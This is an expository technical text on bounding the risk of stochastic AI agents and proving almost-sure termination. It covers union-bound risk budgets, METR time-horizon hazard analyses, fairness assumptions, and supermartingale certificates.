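It also matters whether the bound limits risk per step or per job. An agent that alternates between "wait" and "careful" has, on average, half the per-step risk of one that always chooses "careful", but the same risk per job. A per-step limit can therefore reward an agent for adding waits, so a per-job limit is better here.

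### Why a finite chain eventually fails

If a finite Markov chain can reach an unsafe state from every state, it will almost surely reach an unsafe state.

To prove this, let m be the number of states. The shortest path from any state to an unsafe one has fewer than m steps, so from every state there is a positive probability of failing within m steps. Let q be the smallest of these probabilities, which is positive because there are finitely many of them. Divide the run into blocks of m steps. The agent gets through each block safely with probability at most 1 − q, whatever state it starts the block in. It therefore gets through k blocks safely with probability at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows.

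The restarting file agent fits this description under both always-careful and always-quick, so it will almost surely erase a file under either.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon failure will occur. At one step per second, an agent with a risk of one in a trillion per step would take about 32,000 years on average to fail. For a system that will run for ten years, the probability of failure within that period is more useful.

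### What a bound over unlimited time needs

In a finite chain, the agent has a positive probability of never failing only if it can enter a safe region, meaning a set of safe states that the agent never leaves. Every state outside the largest such region has a path to an unsafe state, so by the same argument the agent almost surely either fails or enters the region. For the original file agent, D is a safe region, which is why always-careful has a 99.01% chance of never erasing a file.

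If the chain has infinitely many states, or the policy changes with time, the risks can also shrink quickly enough. Suppose the risk at step t is 1/(t+1)², for t = 1, 2, and so on. The probability of surviving step t is then t(t+2)/(t+1)². When we multiply these fractions, almost everything cancels, and the probability of surviving n steps is

(n + 2) / (2(n + 1)),

which approaches 1/2. With a risk of 1/(t+1), the probability of surviving step t is t/(t+1), and the product is 1/(n+1), which approaches 0. Both risks fall towards 0, so evidence that an agent's risk keeps falling is not enough for a bound over unlimited time. The sum of the risks has to be finite. (Proving that it is, or bounding the probability directly, usually takes a certificate of the kind described in a later section.)

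Each working action of the restarting file agent is at most 100 times as likely to reach D as F, so under any policy the expected number of completed jobs is at most 100 times the probability of a deletion. A 1% limit on that probability over the agent's whole life therefore allows at most one completed job on average. The agent could shrink its risks by working less and less often, but that wouldn't make each job safer, which is necessary to keep working within a fixed limit.

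### Dividing a risk budget

These calculations suggest a procedure for setting a bound:

1. Fix the exposure, which is the largest number of steps, jobs and copies that the bound has to cover.
2. Set the total probability of a violation that is acceptable over that exposure. (For catastrophic violations, it is disputed whether any such number is acceptable.)
3. Divide the total among the steps, jobs or copies.

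A risk budget of 1% over a million steps allows a risk of 0.00000001 per step. This limit is the same whether one copy of the agent takes a million steps or a thousand copies take a thousand each.

The division is valid because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The sum can be too high, because it counts a run with two violations twice, but it is never too low, whether or not the events are independent.

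Adding up the risks is also nearly exact for small budgets. A constant risk of 0.00000001 per step over a million steps gives a total risk of 0.995%, compared with the budget of 1%. For large totals, the sum is too high. Adding up the risks of 100 careful jobs gives 99%, while the true figure is 63%.

The shares don't have to be equal. We can give a larger share to steps where safety is harder to achieve, or spread a 1% risk budget over unlimited time by allowing a risk of 1% × 1/(t(t+1)) at step t. These shares add up to exactly 1%, but by step 1,000 the allowed risk has fallen to about 0.00000001.

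For the file agent, a limit of 1% over 100 jobs allows a risk of 0.01% per job, about a hundredth of the risk under always-careful. Given the bound on completed jobs, no other choice among the existing actions can meet this limit. The developer would have to improve an action, for instance by cutting the chance that "careful" erases a file from 0.001 to 0.00001.

### Many copies with a shared weakness

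If 100 copies of the file agent each do one careful job, the expected number of deletions is 0.99 however their failures are related, but the probability of at least one deletion depends heavily on that relationship.

| Relation between the copies' failures | At least one deletion | All 100 copies erase a file |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 63% | about 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| all fail together or none does | 0.99% | 0.99% |
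| at most one can fail | 99% | 0 |

The union bound gives 99%, which covers all three cases.

Copies of one agent may share a model, a prompt and a software update, so a single flaw can affect all of them. Compared with independent failures, this makes it less likely that any copy fails but much more likely that all of them fail at once. If a hundred deletions on the same day would be far worse than a hundred spread over a year, the requirement needs a second bound, on the probability that many copies fail together. Multiplying the individual probabilities is not a safe way to show that this bound holds, because it assumes the failures are independent. Without evidence about shared causes, the only upper limit on the probability that all the copies fail is the probability that a given copy fails.

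### Is the risk constant for AI agents?

If the per-step risk is constant, a developer can measure it in short runs and extrapolate to long ones. The best evidence on whether this works comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% and 80% time horizons as the task lengths at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

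In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute a task would take a human. This would make sense if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the task. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling a task's length would square the probability of success. The 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

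For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so constant risk predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that, across models, the 80% horizon is 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Constant risk predicts a factor of about 3.

The constant-risk prediction was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original suite, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Assuming constant risk, the predicted 80% horizon was 93 minutes. METR (2026) later fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, but a 20% cut would still leave a prediction of 74 minutes.

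Newer data from a different source also suggest that success falls more slowly with task length than constant risk predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the second group is about twice as long as the first, constant risk predicts a success rate of 0.46² ≈ 21% for the longer tasks. In March the success rates were 23% and 13%, and the same calculation predicts 5% for the longer tasks.

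METR's horizons for the strongest models are harder to use for this test. METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's November 2026 update adds much longer tasks (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

### Falling risk, or a mixture of tasks

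Success rates therefore fall more slowly with task length than constant risk predicts. One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, in which the probability of success at length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ). Here s sets the scale, and k determines whether the risk falls (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). Hamilton found k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

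The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply k ≈ 0.48, which is closer to the human value, but Hamilton's fit to all its results gave a value similar to other models'. Ord suspected that the difference was noise.

The other explanation is that some tasks are easier than others of the same length, which Ord had raised in a footnote to the original paper. For example, suppose the file agent uses always-careful on half of all folders and always-quick on the other half. Among folders with no deletion so far, the average risk is 2.4% on the first job, 1.5% on the 51st and 1.1% on the 101st. The average falls even though neither policy becomes safer, because most of the always-quick folders have already had a deletion and the remaining folders are mostly handled by always-careful.

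METR's repeated runs show that its tasks vary in this way. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each of these tasks had a 50% success rate, six independent runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of them.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's success curves cannot establish that risk falls within a task. For any curve flat enough to suggest falling risk, some mixture of tasks with constant or even rising risk produces exactly the same curve.

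Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a task has a constant risk λ per minute. Two independent runs of length t both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the probability that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. Averaged over tasks with different λ, the rate at which two runs both succeed should therefore equal the single-run success rate at double the length, as long as the mixture of λ is the same at every length. If risk falls within a task, the rate for two runs should equal the single-run rate at more than double the length, and if risk rises, at less than double.

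Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely on the side of falling risk. On the original suite, all five frontier models had intervals entirely on the side of rising risk, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. Results were weaker on the larger suite, where three of the five frontier models with enough data passed the same test, and none of the ten did when Zhao used only tasks whose length came from timed human attempts.

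Even the stronger result could mean either that risk rises as errors compound or that difficulty grows faster than human time. METR's data cannot be used to distinguish these explanations because no task appears at several lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so an extra minute of human time does not add the same amount of difficulty at every task length.

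This affects extrapolation from short runs. With the mixed folders, assuming a constant 2.4% risk per job gives a 91% chance of a deletion within 100 jobs, while the true average is 80.5%, so the extrapolation overestimates the danger. It would underestimate the danger if the risk rose during a run.

Extrapolating to high reliability is even more uncertain. Starting from Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, constant risk gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. A Weibull curve through its 50% and 80% horizons gives 2.5 seconds, and a curve of the type METR fits gives 7 seconds. These data are far from enough to support a risk budget of 0.00000001 per step.

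### Failing a task and breaking a prohibition

A half-life for task success cannot be used as a half-life for safety, because METR and OpenAI measured how often agents fail to complete tasks, not how often they violate a safety property. In our earlier example, where we cut off always-careful's runs after ten steps, only 0.65% of them had erased a file, but 35% had failed to finish the job. An agent can also do something forbidden on the way to completing a task. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work, one of which is that very few of the tasks punish mistakes.

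It is better to record when the violation first happens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a different event, an agent's decision to make a claim that ends its episode. The study follows each agent for up to 20 steps and estimates the risk at each step from the agents that have not yet made a claim. For deletions, the estimate at step t would be the number of runs with a first deletion at that step, divided by the number that reached it without one. This method does not assume a constant risk, but it covers only as many steps as the test runs do. A mixture of safe and unsafe agents can also still make the average risk appear to fall.

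## Using probability 1 in place of fairness assumptions

Repetition makes a rare success almost certain in the long run, just as it does a rare deletion. A proof that a stochastic agent eventually finishes therefore often doesn't need a fairness assumption, which is the usual tool for proving liveness in systems without probabilities.

To see what fairness is for, suppose we remove the probabilities from the file agent's table and keep only the possible outcomes. A careful step in W can then lead to D, F or W. "D or F eventually happens" fails for always-careful because of the trace W W W…, on which the agent could have stopped at every step but never did. A fairness assumption excludes such traces. It has two common versions:

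- Weak fairness: if a transition is available at every step from some point on, the run takes it infinitely often.
- Strong fairness: if a transition is available infinitely often, the run takes it infinitely often.

Weak and strong fairness differ if, say, the agent needs a file that another program keeps locking and unlocking. Weak fairness allows the agent to miss every opportunity to use the file, because the file never stays unlocked, while strong fairness requires the agent to get it eventually.

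Both versions exclude W W W… for always-careful but not W F F F…, so "D eventually happens" still fails. Katoen and colleagues note that fairness constrains only infinite runs, so safety proofs can ignore it.

### The repeated-chance argument

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability at least c > 0, whatever happened before. The probability that the first n attempts all fail is then at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. The set of traces with infinitely many attempts that all fail therefore has probability 0.

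The same reasoning applies if we start counting at any later attempt. Each starting point adds only a set of traces with probability 0, and there are countably many starting points. So if the attempts never end, the good outcome almost surely happens infinitely often, which is what strong fairness assumes.

Under always-careful, each step in W ends the run with probability 0.101, so the run ends with probability 1 and no fairness assumption is needed. The same holds if another program picks "careful" or "quick" at each step, since either choice ends the run with probability at least 0.101.

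The words "whatever happened before" are essential. Suppose 1% of folders are locked, and nothing the agent does in a locked folder has any effect. The first careful step on a random folder ends the run with probability 0.99 × 0.101 ≈ 0.100, yet only 99% of runs ever end. If the run hasn't ended after 100 steps, the folder is locked with probability 99.8%, and another attempt is almost useless. Retrying a failed request has the same weakness whenever the failure has a lasting cause.

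### Dining philosophers and the scheduler

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, used random choices to solve a problem that deterministic programs cannot solve under the same conditions. Philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. They all run the same program from the same starting state, without a central coordinator. If the program is deterministic, a scheduler can activate the philosophers in turn for one action each, which leaves them all in the same state after every round. Nobody ever eats, because if one philosopher were eating at the end of a round, all of them would be, and neighbours cannot eat at the same time.

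In the randomised program, a hungry philosopher chooses the left or right chopstick with equal probability, waits until it is free and picks it up. If the other chopstick is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. Otherwise, the philosopher puts the first one down and chooses again. Lehmann and Rabin prove that if anyone is hungry, then with probability 1 somebody eventually eats.

Lehmann and Rabin's proof is a repeated-chance argument. If everyone keeps trying, then almost surely there are infinitely many times when two neighbours have each chosen the chopstick farther from the other. Each time, one of the two soon eats with probability at least 1/2. Lehmann and Rabin call proofs of this type "extremely slippery" and say that theirs followed a series of incorrect ones. The program allows a particular philosopher to starve while others eat, so they give a second solution that prevents this.

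The theorem still assumes that the scheduler is fair, meaning that it activates every philosopher infinitely often. An unfair scheduler could keep activating a philosopher who is waiting for a chopstick and never activate the neighbour who is holding it. The scheduler may use the results of all past random choices, but not future ones.

The file agent has the same problem if an operating system decides at each step whether the agent acts carefully or waits, because the operating system can choose "wait" forever.

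*Randomized Dining Philosophers Without Fairness Assumption* (Duflot, Fribourg and Picaronny) removes the actions that change nothing, so a scheduler can no longer waste steps on a philosopher who can only wait. Somebody then eats with probability 1 under every scheduler, fair or not, but a malicious scheduler can make the expected number of actions before that happens at least exponential in the number of philosophers.

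*On the generalized dining philosophers problem* shows that with some other seating arrangements, even a fair scheduler can, with positive probability, stop Lehmann and Rabin's program from making progress. The scheduler repeatedly activates one philosopher until that philosopher randomly chooses a chopstick that someone else already holds, and then moves on to the next.

What the scheduler can see also matters. In a protocol from *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026), Alice and Bob compete to become leader. A scheduler that sees their random draws could delay whoever is about to win until the other catches up. If it cannot see the draws, a leader almost surely emerges, although the scheduler can still determine who it is.

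### Which fairness assumption matches probability 1

*Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, 1983) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite system to reach a goal almost surely under every fair schedule. A computer can check these conditions. Like the graph searches for probability 1, they depend only on which transitions are possible.

When the only requirement is to reach a goal, and the system and the policy's memory are finite, strong fairness and probability 1 give the same answer. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) shows that the two can differ for other temporal requirements. In its example, an agent moves between three places in a line. From either end it moves to the middle, and from the middle it can move to either end.

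Suppose the agent repeats the sequence left, middle, right, middle forever. The trace is strongly fair, because the agent moves from the middle to each end infinitely often. But it does not satisfy the property "at some point the agent is on the left, and two steps later it is on the left again". If both moves from the middle have positive probability, the property almost surely holds.

Aminof and colleagues found that three published planning methods described as handling strong fairness were correct only for probability 1. The methods combine the system with an automaton for the requirement. This doesn't change whether the requirement holds with probability 1, but strong fairness excludes more traces in the combined system than in the original.

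Pnueli's extreme fairness, from 1983, is a stronger assumption. For every condition on the current state, if the system makes a random choice infinitely often while the condition holds, each outcome must also occur infinitely often while it holds. The repeating trace is still extremely fair, because the same conditions on the current state hold at every visit to the middle.

Alpha-fairness, which Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck introduced in 1985, also allows conditions on the past, such as "in the middle, having just come from the left". On the repeating trace, the agent always goes right when this condition holds, so the trace is not alpha-fair. In a finite system, an LTL formula holds almost surely under every scheduler exactly when it holds on every alpha-fair trace. This equivalence holds because conditions on the past can track the state of an automaton for the formula.

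Also in 1985, Vardi used automata to check whether finite concurrent programs meet temporal specifications with probability 1 under every scheduler. *Probabilistic verification* (Pnueli and Zuck, 1993) gave a decision procedure for a restricted temporal logic.

Varacca and Völzer (2006) described fairness using a game rather than a list of conditions. Two players take turns extending a run by finitely many steps, and a property is topologically large if the second player can always make the resulting infinite run satisfy it. For always-careful, "D or F eventually happens" is large because the second player can move to D, but "D eventually happens" is not, because the first player can move to F.

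Varacca and Völzer proved that an omega-regular property of a finite system is large if and only if it has probability 1. Omega-regular properties are those that a finite automaton on infinite traces can recognise, including every property LTL can express.

Other properties can have probability 1 without being large. If we toss a fair coin forever, the long-run proportion of heads is 1/2 with probability 1. But the first player can add enough heads at every turn to push the proportion above 0.9, so the property is not large.

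### Drifting away and shrinking chances

The equivalence also fails in infinite systems. Suppose the earlier walk on the whole numbers, which starts at 1, moves up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3. "The walk reaches 0" is large, because the second player can always walk down to 0, but its probability is only 1/2.

If we swap the two probabilities, the walk reaches 0 almost surely, but this does not follow from strong fairness. The trace 1, 2, 3, 4… never reaches 0, yet it is strongly fair because it visits each number only once, so no transition is available infinitely often.

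In a continuous system, each individual next state may have probability 0, so a run cannot be expected to visit every possible one. *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies fairness to small regions instead. If a region lies within the set of possible next states infinitely often, the run must enter it infinitely often. The paper studies systems that add independent random noise from a fixed bounded distribution at every step. Whenever a region is available, the run then has at least some fixed positive probability of entering it, so by the repeated-chance argument, almost every run is fair under every policy.

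Fairness still does not capture drift. In one example, an agent starts at 0 and each step adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.5. The average step is 0.2, so the agent almost surely reaches the region from 0.5 to 2, which is too wide to jump over. But the trace that moves by −0.1 every time never reaches it, and that trace is fair because it permanently leaves every region it visits.

The argument can also fail for the file agent if its policy changes with time. Suppose that at step t it chooses "careful" with probability 1/(t+1)² and otherwise waits. Its per-step chances of ending the run then have no positive lower bound c. Their sum is also finite, like that of the shrinking per-step risks earlier, so the agent has a positive probability of staying in W forever, about 93.7%.

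### Recent proofs for agreement protocols

Computers that must agree on a value over an unreliable network often make random choices. If messages can take arbitrarily long and a computer may fail, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the computers will reach agreement.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of verified agreement protocols, finds far fewer proofs of liveness than of safety, because liveness also depends on timing, scheduling and sometimes randomness. The Red Belly Blockchain proof it covers restricts the adversary to guarantee fair scheduling.

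In *Verifying Almost-Sure Termination for Randomized Distributed Algorithms*, Enea, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) keep a weak fairness assumption for the scheduler but reason about the random choices with martingales, which track expected values. Their rule covers protocols whose state can grow without limit. Earlier methods either needed a bounded measure of progress or replaced randomness with ordinary fairness. Enea and colleagues used an automatic solver to prove termination for several protocols, including Ben-Or's, both when computers crash and when they behave maliciously.

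*SureDistrib* (Qiu and colleagues, 2026) claims to give the first mechanised proof that an asynchronous agreement protocol tolerating malicious computers terminates with probability 1. Enea and colleagues had published solver-based proofs for such protocols a few months earlier, so the claim seems to depend on what counts as a mechanised proof.

Some methods try to prove liveness for any number of processes at once. *Liveness of Randomised Parameterised Systems under Arbitrary Schedulers (Technical Report)* (2016) includes a version of the dining philosophers without idle steps among its test cases. *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation* (2025) continues work on the same problem.

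### When a learned policy stops choosing at random

A learned policy often samples its actions during training but always takes the most likely action once deployed. Suppose training leaves the file agent with a 95% probability of "wait" and a 5% probability of "careful". The agent waits forever if it always takes the most likely action. If it samples instead, each step in W ends the run with probability 0.05 × 0.101 = 0.00505, so the run ends almost surely, after 198 steps on average.

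The same can happen to a language-model agent at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely next piece of text. Sampling methods that discard unlikely outputs can also remove the action the agent needs. A proof therefore has to use the deployed policy, including its sampling settings. Deterministic choice is not a problem in itself, since always-careful is deterministic and relies only on the environment's randomness.

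### Probability 1 without a deadline

If every attempt succeeds with probability at least c, the average number of attempts is at most 1/c. We can also derive a deadline from c. For instance, always-careful ends within 44 steps with probability at least 99%. Calculating these bounds requires a value for c, but proving that an attempt eventually succeeds with probability 1 only requires that some positive c exists.

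When there is no such c, even the average may be infinite. McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2018) note in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* that the average is infinite for the walk that is equally likely to move up or down, even though this walk reaches 0 almost surely.

Fair scheduling does not provide a deadline either, because a fair scheduler can delay each action by any finite time. A time guarantee needs a limit on this delay. PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers* describes a result by Lynch, Saias and Segala, who assume that a philosopher who is trying to eat never waits more than one time unit for a chance to act. Somebody then eats within 13 time units with probability at least 1/8. If nobody does, the same bound applies to the next 13 units, so the average wait until somebody eats is at most 13 × 8 = 104 time units, however many philosophers there are.

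## Proving that a goal is reached with probability 1

The repeated-chance argument requires a fixed minimum chance of success, and the graph search for probability 1 requires a finite system. When neither condition holds, the usual proof is a certificate, which is a function on states that meets certain conditions at every step. Checking those conditions doesn't require reasoning about infinite runs.

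### Three kinds of termination

Most of this work concerns programs, where reaching the goal means terminating. It distinguishes three guarantees:

- Almost-sure termination: under every policy, the run reaches the goal with probability 1.
- Positive almost-sure termination: under every policy, the expected number of steps to the goal is finite.
- Bounded termination: a single number limits the expected number of steps under all policies.

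Each guarantee implies the ones above it. If there is only one policy, the last two are the same.

Termination can be positive without being bounded. Suppose a policy may gamble as often as it likes before cleaning up. Each gamble ends the run with probability 1/2 and otherwise quadruples the clean-up work, which starts at one step. A policy that stops after n gambles has to clean up with probability 1/2ⁿ, and this takes 4ⁿ steps, so cleaning up adds 2ⁿ steps to the average length of a run. The average is finite for every n, and a policy that never stops gambling takes only two steps on average. But these averages have no upper bound, because 2ⁿ grows without limit as n increases.

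The example depends on policies being deterministic, as *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) defines them. A policy that first picks n at random, with probability 1/2ⁿ for n = 1, 2 and so on, has an infinite average number of steps, because each n adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 step to the average.

### Ranking supermartingales

A supermartingale is a function of the state whose expected next value is never above its current value. A ranking supermartingale is a nonnegative function V of the state whose expected value drops by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step before the goal is reached.

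Such a function bounds the expected time to the goal. Suppose the run starts at a state s, and we stop it once it reaches the goal. Each step before the goal lowers the expected value of V by at least ε. By time n, the expected value of V is therefore at most V(s) minus ε times the expected number of steps taken. Since V is never negative, that expected number is at most V(s)/ε. This holds for every n, so the expected time to the goal is at most V(s)/ε. A time with a finite expected value is finite with probability 1, so the run almost surely reaches the goal.

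For always-careful, let the goal be "D or F", and set V(W) = 1/0.101 ≈ 9.90 and V(D) = V(F) = 0. After one step from W, the expected value of V is 0.899 × 9.90 ≈ 8.90, a drop of 1. With ε = 1, the expected time to reach the goal from W is therefore at most V(W) ≈ 9.90 steps, and this bound is exact.

The same V works if another program chooses between "careful" and "quick" at each step, because a quick step lowers the expected value even more, to 0.48 × 9.90 ≈ 4.75. It does not work if the program can also choose "wait", because waiting leaves V unchanged.

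The bound on the average also limits the probability that the agent is still working after 100 steps to at most 9.90/100, or about 10%. This limit is weak, since the true probability under always-careful is 0.002%.

No ranking supermartingale exists if the goal is D alone, because V would have to keep decreasing forever in F. Always-careful reaches D with probability 99.01%. Proving that a goal is reached with a probability below 1 also requires a bound on the probability of F, which the next section covers.

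Ranking supermartingales are complete for bounded termination, meaning that one exists whenever termination is bounded. We can take V to be the largest expected time to the goal under any policy, which falls in expectation by at least 1 at each step.

Ranking supermartingales also work on infinite systems. Kura, Unno and Tsukada (2026), in *Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points*, consider a walk on the whole numbers that moves down with probability 2/3 and up with probability 1/3. With V = 3x, the expected next value is 3x − 1, so the walk reaches 0 from x in at most 3x steps on average, which is again the exact value. However, 3x + 2ˣ − 1 also falls by exactly 1 per step in expectation, and is far above the true average for large x. A ranking supermartingale therefore gives an upper bound on the expected time but not, by itself, a lower one.

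### The symmetric walk

The symmetric walk, which moves up or down with equal probability, reaches 0 with probability 1, but it has no ranking supermartingale because its expected time to reach 0 is infinite.

An older rule uses a whole-number distance to the goal that decreases with at least a fixed probability at every step. This is the repeated-chance argument again, and it requires the distance to have an upper limit. The walk's distance from 0 has no upper limit, so it does not meet this requirement.

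The rule that McIver and colleagues published in 2018 handles the walk by letting both the size and the probability of a fall depend on the current value. It asks for a function V that is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else, and imposes two conditions:

- The expected next value of V is never above its current value.
- From any state where V has the value v, the next step lowers V by at least d(v) with probability at least p(v). Both d and p are positive for every positive number, and neither increases as v grows.

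For the symmetric walk, V = x, d = 1 and p = 1/2 satisfy both conditions.

The proof starts with a limit H, say 100. While V is at most 100, it falls by at least d(100) with probability at least p(100) at each step. Enough falls in a row would bring the run to the goal, so by the repeated-chance argument, the run almost surely either reaches the goal or takes V above 100. If V exceeds 100 with probability e, those runs contribute at least 100e to its expected value. The expected value can't be above the starting value, so for a walk that starts at 1, e is at most 1%, and the walk reaches 0 with probability at least 99%. Since H can be as large as we like, the probability is 1.

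The rule would be wrong without the requirement that d and p are positive for every positive number. For example, the walk that moves up with probability 2/3 reaches 0 from 1 with probability only 1/2. The function V = 1 − 1/2ˣ is 0 at the goal, positive elsewhere, and constant in expectation. It falls by 1/2ˣ = 1 − V with probability 1/3, so d(v) = 1 − v works for every value that V takes. But V approaches 1 as the walk drifts away from 0, and d(1) would have to be 0. The rule therefore correctly rejects this V.

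### A complete rule

For years nobody knew whether McIver and colleagues' rule could prove every case of almost-sure termination. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, proved that it can, contrary to an earlier conjecture. They also gave a new rule, which splits the work between two functions:

- V is a supermartingale that is 0 at the goal and positive elsewhere. It never has to fall.
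- U is a whole-number distance that is 0 at the goal.

Two side conditions link U and V. For every number r, U must have an upper bound on the states where V is at most r, and at each random step from those states, U must fall with at least some fixed positive probability. Both the bound and the probability may depend on r. At steps without randomness, including a policy's choices, U must fall and V must not rise, whichever option the policy picks.

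If V stays below some r during a run, the run almost surely reaches the goal, by the repeated-chance argument. The remaining runs, on which V is unbounded, have probability 0 because a nonnegative supermartingale almost surely converges to a finite value.

The separate distance makes some proofs much simpler. In one of the paper's examples, a number x starts at 2. In each round, the program either replaces x with 2ˣ or begins counting down from x to 0, with equal probability. After three replacements, the countdown takes 65,536 steps. The distance U can be the number of countdown steps left, plus one if the countdown hasn't started. V rises by 1 with each replacement, falls by 1 when the countdown begins, and does not need to fall during it. Under the 2018 rule, a single function has to serve as both U and V. It can at most double with each replacement, but it must fall on every step of a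 countdown whose length grows exponentially, so the falls have to be tiny.

### Why a certificate always exists

To prove that their rule is complete, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana number the reachable states, with the goal as 0. Let R(i, n) be the highest probability, under any policy, of getting from state i to a state numbered n or higher.

If the program almost surely terminates, R(i, n) approaches 0 as n grows. For any margin of error ε > 0, there is a number k such that, under every policy, the run ends within k steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Only finitely many states are reachable within k steps, so the probability of reaching a state numbered higher than all of them is at most ε.

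For a fixed n, R is a supermartingale, but it never exceeds 1, and the rule generally needs an unbounded V. Summing R over every n might give infinity, so the proof sums it only over a sequence n₁, n₂, … that grows fast enough for R(i, nⱼ) to be at most 1/2ʲ whenever i ≤ j. This sum is finite at every state, and only finitely many states have a sum below any given limit. U is the length of the shortest path to the goal in the worst case over policies.

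We can apply this construction to the symmetric walk, numbering each state by its position. Starting from i, the walk reaches n before 0 with probability i/n, so the sequence is nⱼ = j × 2ʲ, or 2, 8, 24, 64 and so on. The resulting V grows slowly but without limit, from about 0.69 at position 1 to 2.68 at position 10 and 7.89 at position 1,000.

The theorem covers programs whose random choices are discrete and whose policies choose among finitely many options at each step. The paper leaves open whether a similar rule exists for programs that sample from continuous distributions.

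### How hard the questions are

A complete rule does not give us an algorithm for finding certificates, because its conditions are statements of arithmetic and no algorithm can prove every true statement of arithmetic. This difficulty is unavoidable because deciding almost-sure termination is harder than the ordinary halting problem.

A program halts if there is some number of steps after which it has stopped. It terminates almost surely if, for every margin of error, there is a number of steps after which the probability that it has stopped is within that margin of 1. Questions of the form "for every number, is there a number such that…", where a computer can check the rest, belong to the class Π⁰₂. Questions in the class Σ⁰₂ have the form "is there a number such that, for every number, …". Whether a program's expected running time is finite is a Σ⁰₂ question, because the time is finite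 if there is a bound that the average number of steps run, counting only the first n, never exceeds for any n.

| Question | One fixed policy | Every policy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure termination | Π⁰₂-complete | Π⁰₂-complete |
| Positive almost-sure termination | Σ⁰₂-complete | Π¹₁-complete |
| Bounded termination | Σ⁰₂-complete | Σ⁰₂-complete |

"Complete" here means that the question is among the hardest in its class. The results for one fixed policy come from *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015). The paper also shows that determining whether a program almost surely terminates on every input is no harder than determining this for one input, whereas for the ordinary halting problem, the version about every input is harder.

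Positive termination under every policy is the outlier in the table. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana established its classification in 2023. The question quantifies over all policies, and each policy is an infinite object, so it falls outside the classes defined by quantifying only over whole numbers. Bounded termination is a much easier question because the bound is fixed first and must work for every policy.

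A ranking supermartingale cannot always certify positive termination. In the gambling example, one with ε = 1 would have to be at least 4ⁿ when the clean-up begins after n gambles. Its starting value would then have to be at least 2ⁿ for every n, which is impossible for a real number. The 2023 rule instead uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers with infinite values but still cannot decrease forever. It assigns rank ω, the first ordinal above every whole number, to the starting state and a finite rank to each clean-up.

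The rule also requires a proof that the rank falls within a bounded expected time. The rule is sound only if every random choice in the program either continues the run or ends it, with probability 1/2 each. In other programs, a policy could use earlier random outcomes to pick n, which makes the average infinite, as above. An algorithm can rewrite any program into the required form.

### Duties that recur forever

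Reaching B once does not prove "always eventually B", because the trace must keep returning to B. Certificates for such properties use Streett pairs. A Streett pair consists of two sets of states, A and B, and a trace satisfies it if the trace visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. If A contains the states with a pending request and B the states with a grant, the pair rules out traces where requests are pending infinitely often but grants eventually stop. We can express any omega-regular property, and so any LTL formula, as finitely many Streett pairs by combining the system with an automaton.

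A Streett supermartingale is a nonnegative function r whose expected value falls by at least ε at states in A but not B, may rise by at most a fixed M at states in B, and does not rise anywhere else. If a run kept visiting A after its last visit to B, r would keep falling on average and eventually become negative.

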